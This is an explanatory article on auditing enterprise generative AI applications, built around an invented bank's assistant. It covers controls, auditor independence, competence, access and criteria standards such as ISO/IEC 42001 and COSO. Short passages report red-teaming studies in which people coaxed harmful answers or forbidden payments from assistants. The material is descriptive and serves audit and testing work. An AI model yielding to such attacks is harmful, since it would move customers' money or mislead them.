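# Auditing generative AI systems in enterprises: what auditors check, who they are, and what an audit can certify

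## What an audit of a generative AI application is, and how it differs from model evaluation

An audit of a generative AI application is an independent, documented examination of whether the application meets requirements fixed in advance. These applications use a generative model to write text or take actions. Examples include assistants that answer a company's customers, search tools for its staff, and agents that change records in its business systems. The organisation's internal auditors or an outside firm may carry out the audit. Much of the published work on the quality of generative AI concerns model evaluation, which is a different activity that involves giving a model a chosen set of test inputs and measuring its answers. Auditors use evaluations, and some evaluators call their own work auditing, but an application that does well in an evaluation can still do badly in an audit.

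### The model and the application around it

Take an invented bank that runs a customer-service assistant on its website and in its phone app. The assistant holds 200,000 conversations a quarter. Some 180,000 of them are routine (card deliveries, opening hours, what a fee is for), 18,000 move money, and 2,000 concern complaints or financial hardship. The bank did not train the language model that writes the replies. It rents the model from an AI company and reaches it through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. Around the model the bank has built the rest of the assistant:

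- instructions, a hidden text at the head of every conversation that lays down whose assistant this is and which subjects are off limits;
- a store of documents, such as fee schedules and product terms, from which the software picks passages and hands them to the model along with the customer's question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG);
- tools with which the model can look up a balance, block a card or prepare a payment;
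- filters that stop certain messages on the way in or out;
- people: the contact-centre staff who take over difficult conversations, the reviewers who approve some payments, and whoever keeps the documents up to date.

All of this together is the application. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, makes the same distinction between the model as the engine and the application as the complete product. It also shows how the same weakness can have different consequences as the product does more. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot with the same weakness may invent a refund policy, and if it can also issue refunds, it may pay out the wrong one or claim to have paid one it never sent.

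A second bank could rent the same model, leave last year's fee schedule in its document store, and end up with an assistant that misquotes fees. Behaviour also shifts when nobody has made such a mistake. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers to identical prompts sent through the API and through the public chat product. It covered seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families and nine sets of test questions, with five runs of each. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and repeated runs of the same question agreed more often (96.9% of the time, against 94.8%). The gap was much larger for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, where it scored 19 points lower in the chat product. On a test of social bias, it beat GPT 5.3 Instant through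 the API but lost to it in the chat product, so a buyer who chose between them by API score would have picked the one that did worse in chat.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model serves each chat product, so part of the gap may come from different models rather than from the software around them. The 3.4-point figure also can't be used as an estimate for the bank, which builds on the API and adds layers of its own. The finding that the model's score was a poor guide to the product does still apply there. When the researchers added the publicly known parts of the chat products' hidden instructions to the start of the API prompts, the typical accuracy gap barely changed.

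The product built around a model can also make its behaviour better or worse. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond over several turns of conversation, ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the differences were much smaller, and this time the chat product showed more of the bad behaviours. Companies often add document retrieval to make answers more reliable. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared eleven models with and without it and found that it can make a model less safe, even when the model is safe on its own and the documents are harmless.

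### What makes an examination an audit

The most widely applicable definition comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence" and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, meaning the policies and processes by which an organisation pursues its objectives, but allows other uses if the auditors have the competence that the subject needs. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission, expressly includes products and services among the things that can be audited. The bank's assistant is a service, and how the bank runs it is part of a management system,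 so an auditor can examine either or both.

ISO/IEC and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, define independence differently. ISO/IEC defines it as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines it more loosely, as freedom from conditions that may impair the audit function's ability to do its work without bias. An employee of the bank can meet the IIA's definition but would struggle to meet a strict reading of ISO/IEC's. The minimum for both is that auditors must not be responsible for what they audit, as stated in a note to ISO's definition that the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces on its *Audit* page. The team that wrote the assistant's instructions therefore cannot audit it. How much more separation is needed depends on the kind of auditor.

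Criteria are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence against. They may come from law, contracts, industry standards or the organisation's own policies, and ISO/IEC add that they must exist before the audit begins, because otherwise the auditor cannot know what information to gather. For the bank, "Every fee the assistant quotes matches the schedule in force that day" is a workable criterion. "The assistant is helpful" is a much worse one. ISO/IEC permit general requirements, so it isn't ruled out, but ISO also want auditors working separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, and two auditors given only the word "helpful" probably would not.

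ISO defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the criteria and can be verified. Suppose the bank's head of payments tells the auditor that staff review every large transfer. To check this, the auditor finds the review records, compares them with the payments that went out, and counts the large transfers that lack a review. Much of this evidence is in the log, the stored record of what the application received, retrieved, did and answered.

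Documentation lets someone else retrace the work by recording which conversations the auditor read, which weeks they came from, which version of the assistant was running, and why a given answer counted as a failure. ISO also expects the report to disclose serious obstacles the auditors met and any unresolved disagreement with the audited organisation. If the bank withheld a month of logs, for example, the report should disclose that.

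The IIA uses "finding" to mean a gap between a criterion and what the auditor observed, while ISO also uses the word for confirmed conformity. The auditor forms a conclusion from the findings, and assurance is the confidence that this conclusion gives its readers. "Reasonable" assurance is based on more evidence than "limited" assurance.

### Model evaluation

ISO/IEC define testing and audit separately. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure, and the resulting value can be correct even if no requirement exists. If an evaluator puts 500 banking questions to a model and it answers 455 correctly, the result is 91%, whether or not anyone considers that good enough. An auditor must also compare the result with a requirement, so somebody must have decided beforehand what share of correct answers the bank requires, on which questions, and for which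 customers.

Model evaluation measures how a model, or an application built on one, behaves on a chosen set of test inputs. The best-known evaluations use benchmarks, which are standard question sets that allow comparison between models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends benchmarks where time, expertise or resources are short, but states that they cannot meet every aim of evaluation. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced a separate framework for assessing the real-world impact of whole AI systems. An evaluation of the bank's entire assistant, including its documents and tools, is much better evidence about the assistant than a benchmark score for the model. It is still an evaluation rather than an audit, because testing the whole assistant does not supply criteria, independence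 or a review of what happened last quarter.

| | Audit | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The application, including its staff and records, over a stated period | A model or an application, in the version present at the test |
| Question asked | Does it meet these criteria, and did the controls work? | How does it behave on these inputs? |
| Evidence | Logs, documents, interviews, real conversations, test results | The outputs for the test inputs, and their grades |
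| Who does it | Someone who is not responsible for the application | Anyone with access: developer, operator or outside tester |
| When | Once criteria exist, usually looking back over months of use | Typically before release and after changes |
| Output | Findings and a conclusion against the criteria | Scores, failure rates and examples of failures |

An application's risk score can depend heavily on how it is tested. In a NIST (2025) pilot, evaluators tested each of several applications in three ways: with prewritten prompts, with testers who attacked it, and with testers who used it as ordinary people might. NIST scored the risk from 0 to 10, with higher scores being worse. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the prewritten prompts but 2.80 in ordinary use. An application meant to discuss television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29 on the prewritten prompts and 4.29 in ordinary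 use. An auditor who receives one such score from the organisation therefore needs to know which kind of test produced it.

### Red teaming, monitoring and advice

Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail. It finds weaknesses that ordinary test questions miss, but its success rate depends on the attackers as much as on the system. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people try to get harmful answers from a conversational shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents. The average share of successful attacks was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it. Red teaming gives an auditor good evidence that a particular failure is possible, but rates like these are weak evidence of how often customers encounter it, because ordinary shoppers are not trying to make the assistant fail.

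Monitoring is the operator's ongoing observation of an application in use. According to NIST (2026), its purposes include confirming that a system works reliably in real conditions and tracking unforeseen outputs and drift, the gradual change of behaviour over time. The bank's operations team might count complaints daily and receive an alert when the count jumps. The records are useful to an auditor, but the people monitoring the application are usually also responsible for it. An auditor also examines the monitoring itself, for example by checking whether the alert fired in March and whether anybody responded.

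Consultants and internal auditors also give advice. The IIA distinguishes this advisory work from assurance. An adviser might help design a new process, but issues no conclusion on which others may rely. Someone who helped the bank write its payment rules is badly placed to judge later whether those rules are any good.

Outside the standards, "AI audit" is used for several different activities, so a reader has to check what was actually done. Park and colleagues define AI auditing as systematic probing with diverse inputs to uncover failures, which is red teaming in the vocabulary above. Wang and colleagues call their benchmark comparison an audit, following a tradition of researchers who examine products from the outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the term to the safety and security practices of whole AI companies. "Alignment auditing" means probing a model for hidden aims, which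 is different from auditing an application. Accountants are also uneasy with the term. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware prefers "assurance over AI", since "AI audit" could also mean a financial audit in which the auditor uses AI. Caseware itself avoids "assurance" and writes "evaluation report", because in many places the law regulates who may use the word "assurance".

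### How audits and evaluations overlap

An audit may include an evaluation, because real conversations will not cover everything a criterion requires. If no customer asked about a rare kind of loan last quarter, for example, the auditor can ask the assistant thirty questions about it and grade the answers. This takes an evaluator's skills, but it is part of the audit because the auditor draws the questions from a criterion and uses the result in a documented judgement of whether that criterion is met.

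An evaluation can also be audited. Suppose the bank claims that its assistant answered 96% of test questions correctly. ISO/IEC calls confirming such a claim about past results "verification". The auditor checks where the questions came from, who graded the answers, and whether the version tested is the one customers use. Wang and colleagues show what checking the grading can involve. They graded answers with software, then reviewed 1,280 graded items by hand and found that the human and automatic judgments agreed on 98.7%. The review was careful, but they were checking their own work. Before relying on the bank's 96%, an auditor would want someone other than the original evaluators to repeat at least part of such a check.

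### Excellent scores, failed audit, and the reverse

Suppose the bank's model scores 97% on a set of banking questions, near the top of the market. In April the bank raised its overdraft fee and put the new schedule on its website, but nobody replaced the old one in the assistant's document store. For the rest of the quarter the assistant quotes the old fee. It would still get full marks on a reading comprehension test, because its answers match the document it was given. But it fails the audit's criterion on fees, and the finding concerns the bank's handling of its documents, which a better model would not have fixed.

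A high average score can hide poor results in a small group of conversations. The 2,000 conversations about complaints and hardship make up 1% of the quarter's total. If the assistant mishandled all of them and handled everything else properly, its success rate would still be 99%. An evaluator would see the problem by breaking the results down by type of conversation, as Singapore AISI recommends. An auditor working to a criterion written specifically for customers in hardship would have to check those customers' conversations.

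In the reverse case, the bank switches to a cheaper model that scores 78% on the same questions and is poor at arithmetic. The engineers know this and limit what the model does. A lookup tool inserts fees directly, the customer confirms each payment on a separate screen, and staff handle anything outside a short list of subjects. An auditor reviews the quarter's records and finds that the application met every criterion. It passes with a mediocre model, which is reasonable given what the bank asks of the assistant.

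It also exposes a weakness of audits, which is that they test only what their criteria cover. This assistant might hand half its conversations to staff and exasperate everybody, and the audit would produce no finding because no criterion dealt with how often it did so. A company's claim to have been audited therefore means little to someone who doesn't know the criteria. The danger is larger when the audit never examines the assistant's answers. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, the American accountants' association, told the Journal of Accountancy that engagements at companies that merely use AI may focus more on governance, while checks of whether a system functions are more likely at its developer. A bank could then pass on its committees, policies and training records while its assistant kept misquoting fees.

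### Controls: designed well, operated well

Many criteria concern controls. The IIA defines a control as any action by management, the board or others to manage risk and make it likelier that the organisation reaches its objectives. In an AI application, a control is a measure, such as a filter, a review step or an alert, meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. Auditors examine its design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if people and software carried it out as described, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether they did so throughout the period under audit.

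One of the bank's controls is a payment hold. When the assistant prepares a payment of more than 1,000 euros to someone the customer has never paid, the software holds the money until a member of staff approves the transfer. The bank uses the hold because fraudsters talk customers into sending them money and the model may misread an amount.

To judge the design, the auditor reads the rule, checks how the software applies it and follows one payment from request to release. The auditor finds that the rule applies to each payment separately, so a customer under a fraudster's influence can send 900 euros three times without a reviewer seeing any of the payments. Even if staff reviewed every held payment promptly and carefully all quarter, the 2,700 euros would still leave the account. The remedy is to change the rule, for instance by applying it to the day's total payments to the same new payee.

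Suppose the bank had made that change before the quarter began, so the design was sound. Under the new rule, 1,200 payments should have waited for approval. In the log, the auditor finds that a reviewer approved 1,164 of them before the bank released the money. The other 36, or 3%, went out without approval, all on two Sundays when the review desk had no staff and a duty manager switched off the hold to clear the queue. The rule was sound, but the bank did not follow it on those two Sundays. Changing the software's rule again would not fix this; the bank needs weekend staff, or a hold that a duty manager cannot switch off alone.

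An evaluator who tested the assistant before release would have correctly found that the hold worked, but the test did not include the review desk, the Sundays or the impatient manager. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that, at companies building the most advanced models, audits of the systems around a model can show whether controls work in live operation, which a controlled test cannot. They also expect assurance about a model's own behaviour to become outdated sooner than assurance about logging, access and monitoring, because models and the tricks that defeat them change faster. The bank's AI supplier may replace the model several times a year, and each replacement makes the old test scores weaker evidence about the assistant but does not change what happened to the 36 payments.

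## Who performs the audit

Five kinds of auditor might examine the bank's assistant: the bank's own internal auditors, an accounting firm, a certification body, a technical testing firm, and a regulator or public auditor. They differ in who appoints them, how much they can see, and what they may conclude. The table shows the usual arrangement, though contracts and national law change the details. The audit committee is the group of directors who oversee a company's audits.

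| Auditor | Who appoints and pays | Usual access | Reports to | May conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | The organisation, ideally through the audit committee | Nearly everything the organisation holds | The audit committee and management | Whether controls worked and criteria were met, mainly for the organisation's own use |
| Accounting firm | The organisation, by contract | Records, controls and staff within the agreed scope | The organisation, which may pass the report to customers | A formal conclusion with reasonable or limited assurance |
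| Certification body | The organisation, by contract | Documents, records and staff of the management system | The organisation, which may show others the certificate | Whether the management system meets a published standard |
| Testing firm | The organisation or its AI supplier | Often only the running application | Whoever ordered the test | How the application behaved in the test, and whether that met an agreed threshold |
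| Regulator or public auditor | The state, with money from taxes or industry fees | Whatever the law allows it to demand | Government, legislature or public | Whether the organisation broke the rules or, for public bodies, used its powers and money properly |

### Internal auditors and the three lines

In the IIA's three lines model, the first line is the staff who run a service and manage its risks from day to day. At the bank, these are the product team, the contact centre and the desk that reviews held payments. The second line is the risk, compliance and security specialists, who set limits for the operating staff and check whether they keep to them. Internal audit is the third line. Its staff examine everyone else's work, run none of it, and report to the board as well as to management.

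In the case of the 36 payments that left the bank without approval, the duty manager who switched off the payment hold was operating staff. The fraud-risk team, in the second line, should have received an alert. If it didn't, an internal auditor would report gaps in both the hold and its supervision, and the gap in supervision might worry the board more. Risk teams also test controls and write reports, but this work isn't an audit if the same team wrote the rule it tests.

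Gomez and colleagues expect a well-designed internal audit function to complement external evaluations and to give boards and regulators assurance about the whole system of controls. They were writing about AI developers, but the argument also applies to the bank, where the problem may be in the software, the staffing or the document store. One weakness is that internal auditors are employees. Reporting to the audit committee protects them from the managers they criticise, but only as far as the committee is willing to back them.

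### Accounting firms

In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell assurance over AI systems, according to the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025). They hoped their reputation in financial audits would win them the work. Some insurers had already begun to cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools, including customer-service chatbots, which gave clients another reason to want proof that their systems worked.

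PwC (2025) launched its "Assurance for AI" in the United States that same month, with teams that combine knowledge of machine learning with experience in controls and audit. PwC UK (2025) followed in July. It offers formal independent assurance over the controls around AI systems, under professional standards such as those of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, and calls this "distinct from" its advisory services. Those services include testing an AI system's accuracy, fairness and robustness. A bank that bought only the formal assurance could therefore get a conclusion about its controls but not about how often its assistant is right.

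KPMG's September 2025 AI assurance offering ranges from testing models to attestation, a formal independent report against a defined standard. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) lists among these standards SOC reports, which cover a service provider's controls, and FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Neither was written to measure the quality of a chatbot's answers. *Trusted AI Assurance*, published by Singapore's Economic Development Board, says KPMG describes its service there as an independent assessment, not a certification exercise.

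In April, EY (2026) announced services for audit and non-audit clients covering AI diagnostics, governance, risk management and controls, and described the complexities of giving assurance on AI as "still emerging". In August, Deloitte (2026) expanded a range of services that includes both advice, such as redesigning a client's controls, and third-party assurance reports. A client of such a firm needs to ask whether it is buying advice or assurance, and whether the firm's consultants designed anything that its assurance team will test. The rules are stricter where the firm also audits the client's accounts, and KPMG's announcements include a disclaimer that some services may not be permissible for its audit clients.

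These announcements describe the services for sale, but not how many engagements have been completed or how many ended badly for the client. The profession also hasn't settled whether its existing rules are enough. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the English and Welsh accountants' institute (ICAEW), reports the views of the institute's Esther Mallowah. She says auditors can apply ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, but she considers it open to debate whether AI needs further guidance or standards.

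### Certification bodies and accreditation

A certification body audits an organisation against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. For AI the usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system. A recognised authority, usually national, examines the certification body and accredits it if it is competent and impartial. In Britain this authority is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

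The British certifier BSI was the first body UKAS accredited to certify AI management systems. BSI (2025) announced this in November 2025, along with an accreditation from the Dutch authority, and warned that the rush to advertise AI audits raised questions of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells certification, so it gains if customers avoid its unaccredited rivals. Buyers can, however, check whether UKAS has accredited a certifier, since UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* directs readers to a public list of accredited bodies. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing UKAS's pilot and twelve more were in a second group. Other schemes have no separate authority to accredit auditors. For example, AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, accredits its own.

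ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the requirements for these certifiers (ISO/IEC, 2025). It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the older standard for everyone who certifies management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers seeking accreditation, shows the clauses of both standards side by side. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not outsource its audits and needs insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the bank could advertise that its AI management system is certified but could not put a certification mark on the assistant.

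### Testing firms, regulators and public auditors

Testing firms probe the application. Suppose one sends the bank's assistant 2,000 messages of the kind fraudsters use and gets it to prepare a forbidden payment 14 times. The firm can report those 14 failures and how it caused them. As with any red teaming, it can't report how often they happen in ordinary use. If it saw only the assistant's replies, it also doesn't know whether the payment hold would have stopped the money. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

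A regulator can audit a bank's AI assistant without the bank's invitation. The bank's supervisor can typically demand records, question staff and order changes, and can penalize the bank if it refuses. But the supervisor chooses what to examine and may not look at the assistant for years, so its silence is not evidence that the assistant works. Public auditors, such as national audit offices, examine government departments and other public bodies and usually report to the legislature. They would examine a tax authority's assistant, but ordinarily not a private bank's.

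### Independence

An auditor who helped to build a control has a reason to find that it works. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore bars certifiers from consulting for their certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also bars them from carrying out those clients' internal audits, even if the work is called an "inspection" or "assessment".

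A certifier may still point out weaknesses. At the bank, it could report that a customer can send 900 euros three times without triggering the payment hold. It could not tell the bank to apply the limit to the day's total, because that would be a specific solution, which the certifier would then have to audit the next year.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a recognised safeguard is for anyone who has consulted for a client to wait at least two years before taking part in its certification. A consultant who finished writing the assistant's instructions in March 2026 would therefore stay off the bank's audit until at least March 2028.

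The bank still pays the certifier, can hire a different one next time, and would prefer a favorable result. NABCB reviews whether certifiers have examined their own sources of income for the pressure this creates. That is sensible, but paid auditors in other industries have been lax under similar rules.

### Competence

Avani Desai heads Schellman, an American firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, contrasts technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and methods of attack, with assurance professionals, who know governance, controls and evidence. Neither background is enough for every part of an AI audit. An engineer may find the flaw in the assistant's retrieval software but then draw a useless sample of conversations, and an accountant may sample well without seeing why the assistant picked the wrong document.

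ISO/IEC 42006 deals with this by setting requirements for the team as well as for each member. A note to the standard concedes that the necessary skills are "potentially not present in one natural person". Each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level;
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work with AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
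- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, within the last five years.

The requirement of one year of AI work is modest, since someone could meet it with a year in image recognition and never have examined a chat assistant. But the team as a whole must cover the technology and business in scope, so a team auditing the bank would need expertise in both language models and payments. Few people have much experience with these audits yet, and during a transition period ISO/IEC allow aspiring team leaders to count information-security audits in place of audits against ISO/IEC 42001.

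Individuals can now also obtain qualifications. In August 2026 UKAS accredited the training and certification company PECB to certify people as lead auditors and lead implementers under ISO/IEC 42001, which PECB (2026) describes as a first. The accreditation gives employers some reason to trust the certificate. But the certificate covers competence in management systems, so an employer who needs someone to judge 400 conversations about hardship should ask for other proof.

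### Access

An auditor with every qualification can still only judge what the organisation lets them see. Consider the bank's outdated overdraft fee at four levels of access:

| What the auditor can see | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | The assistant quotes the wrong fee when asked |
| Logs | How many customers received the wrong fee, and since when |
| Configuration and documents | The store still holds the old schedule |
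| Staff | Nobody had the job of replacing it |

With the first level alone, the auditor could report the error but not its size or cause. At the later levels, staff may misremember, and a log may omit which document the assistant retrieved. Even full access at the bank doesn't include the rented model's training data or internals, because the bank has never had them. The auditor depends on what the AI company discloses about those.

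Before an audit starts, ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to ask the client which records it can't show them for confidentiality reasons, and to decide whether they can audit adequately without those records. If the bank withheld all conversations about hardship and the certifier judged them essential, the certifier would have to tell the bank that the audit could not take place until the two agreed on access. Settling this first is better than discovering the gap halfway through, when both sides have spent money and want a report.

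### The British plan for a market in outside audits

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) examines why outside auditors struggle. It counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and estimates that this could grow to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Independent third-party assurance firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

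techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, sets out four obstacles. Buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. Providers struggle to find people who combine machine learning with law, ethics, governance and standards, and have to train auditors themselves because practical courses are scarce and expensive. Audited companies hold back information, whether to protect trade secrets or because they don't know what an auditor needs. And there is too little support for new testing methods, although AI capabilities keep changing.

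To improve the quality of audits, the government considered certifying professionals, certifying processes such as a bias audit, and accrediting firms. All three options had drawbacks. ICAEW reports that process certification could favour large firms, because similar schemes in cyber security had proved slow and costly, and that the technical standards needed to accredit firms were few and narrow. The government chose to certify professionals first. It also announced £11 million for new assurance methods.

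A consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing, started work in June 2026. In its first year it is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that auditors need, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). These are groundwork for a later certification scheme, so a bank can't yet use them to choose an auditor. Accreditation has moved faster. When the roadmap appeared, UKAS accredited none of the existing certifications for AI assurance, according to Bourne and Leader's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*. BSI's accreditation two months later covers management systems but not audits of applications such as the bank's assistant.

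### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. It concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

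1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems found;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The arrangement resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord does not cover the bank's assistant, but the bank may rent its model from a signatory and want to rely on the outside auditor's conclusions.

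Desai objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise with a thorough examination or with a narrow test by a firm that had helped design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited assessments and was among the seven certifiers in UKAS's first group, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. The objection is still valid, because "independent" alone does not settle whether a firm may audit a developer it advised the year before. *Frontier AI Auditing* had already called in January for credible oversight of auditors and for standard assurance levels that define what an audit can and cannot conclude.

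### Choosing between internal and external audit

Internal auditors know the organisation and can return every month to check whether a repair has lasted. They can see sensitive conversations without a new contract, and staff may tell a colleague about shortcuts sooner than they would tell a stranger. But internal auditors may lack AI skills, and because they work for the company they judge, customers and business partners have little reason to trust their findings.

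An outside auditor brings independence and experience from other clients. Imperial College London found that skills shortages, a lack of resources, the wish for independent testing and possible savings drive demand for third-party AI assurance in defence and security. Most of these reasons would apply to a bank too. But outsiders take time to learn how the assistant works, and they see it for a few weeks under a scope the client has helped to set. Their fee may also be hard to justify for a modest application. Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that not every agent needs independent certification, and that the effort should be proportionate to the agent's purpose, authority and access. This advice runs against KPMG's commercial interest, since the firm sells AI assurance.

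The bank can use both internal and outside auditors. Its internal auditors could test the payment hold each quarter and hire a language-model specialist to help test the assistant's conversations about hardship, while keeping responsibility for the conclusion. If a retailer then wanted to offer the same assistant to its own cardholders, it would have good reason to ask for an outside auditor's report. A staff search tool that only finds the canteen menu and the holiday rules probably doesn't need frequent audits of either kind.

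## Choosing the criteria

Without an agreed criterion, two auditors can judge the same answer differently, and managers can dismiss whichever judgment they dislike. Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant what it costs to withdraw cash abroad, and the assistant gives the right percentage but leaves out the fixed charge that comes on top. One auditor marks the answer correct because everything in it is true, while the other marks it wrong because the customer will pay more than she expects. A rule that a quoted price must include every charge would settle the disagreement.

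The auditor and the bank should agree on the criteria in writing before anyone counts failures. An auditor who sets the pass mark afterwards can decide whether the system passes, and by then the bank will have strong views about where to set the mark.

### What makes a criterion usable

ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the report's readers must have access to them. For an AI application, auditors can check whether each criterion is specific, measurable, relevant and available.

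A specific criterion defines the kind of answer, the conversations it covers and what counts as a failure. COSO, an American committee on internal control sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, describes a case in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). A legal team used generative AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Accuracy was high on clean PDFs but dropped sharply on scanned faxes. A separate requirement for each type of document would have exposed this problem, which a criterion of "high accuracy on contracts" could have hidden.

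A criterion is measurable only if the evidence for it exists. "At least 95% of customers understand the reply" contains a number, but the log doesn't record what customers understood.

Auditors looking for things to measure can easily choose criteria that aren't relevant. "The assistant replies within two seconds" is specific and simple to check, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether customers in financial hardship get the right advice. Readers also need access to the criteria. If the audit report concludes that the assistant met "the bank's internal accuracy standard" but the bank keeps that standard secret, the reader learns only that the bank has a standard.

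### What the published sources cover

Few organisations need to write all their criteria from scratch. Besides ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2, AIUC-1 and COSO's guidance, an auditor can draw on the IIA's Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework and NIST's generative AI profile, both from 2024. These six documents were written for different purposes, and three of them do not define what counts as a pass.

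| Source | Subject | What a pass means | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certifier found that the management system meets the standard | Whether the assistant's answers are right |
| COSO's guidance | Internal control over generative AI | No certificate exists; management or an auditor judges the controls | How many errors are acceptable |
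| IIA framework | How internal auditors examine AI | Nobody passes it; it guides the auditor | The criteria for a particular application |
| NIST's profile | Risks of generative AI and suggested actions | No certificate exists; its use is voluntary | Which actions are enough |
| SOC 2 | A service provider's controls | An accountant concluded that the controls met the chosen criteria | How often the product is wrong |
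| AIUC-1 | The security, safety and reliability of a particular agent | The agent went through tests and an audit against the standard | How often it fails in ordinary use, and anything outside the scope |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set a policy and objectives for AI, assess its risks, measure its performance, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The organisation must also record which of the standard's 38 listed controls it applies and why it leaves out the others. A bank could set its own target of 85% correct answers, measure the share honestly, act whenever it fell short, and still be certified. It could also limit the certificate's scope to the team that builds its fraud models, so a reader can't assume the certificate covers the customer-service assistant without checking the scope.

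COSO published its guidance on 23 February 2026. It applies the five components and 17 principles of COSO's 2013 framework for internal control, which many companies already use for financial reporting, and sorts generative AI into eight types of use:

- extracting data from documents and messages;
- cleaning and combining data;
- processing and reconciling transactions;
- coordinating tasks with several steps;
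- forecasting and analysis;
- monitoring for anomalies;
- retrieving and summarising knowledge;
- working with people through chat.

The bank's assistant belongs to several types. It retrieves fee information, chats with customers and prepares payments, and each of these needs its own controls. For transactions, COSO recommends locking the configuration and requiring several people to approve any change. The duty manager who acted alone in switching off the payment hold on two Sundays would have violated a criterion based on that advice.

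COSO also want organisations to set measurable objectives for every use. They offer sample metrics, such as accuracy by type of document and the share of uncertain records sent for review, but the organisation has to set the acceptable values. COSO expect organisations to rely less on a single pass or fail and more on tolerance ranges for several qualities, such as accuracy, bias and data leakage. This suits a technology that will always make some mistakes. But a wide enough range would let any result pass, so the bank should fix the ranges before it sees the results. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises treating the guidance as an extension of the 2013 framework and not as a prescriptive rulebook, which seems right given how much COSO leave to the organisation.

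COSO's distinction between relying on AI and merely using it can also help make a criterion more precise. COSO draws the distinction for controls over financial reporting, but it also applies to the payment desk. If a reviewer approves a held payment after reading only the assistant's summary, the control relies on the assistant. If the reviewer checks the original request and the payee, the assistant has only saved time. Both reviews would meet the criterion "A member of staff reviews every held payment", so the bank should specify what the reviewer must look at.

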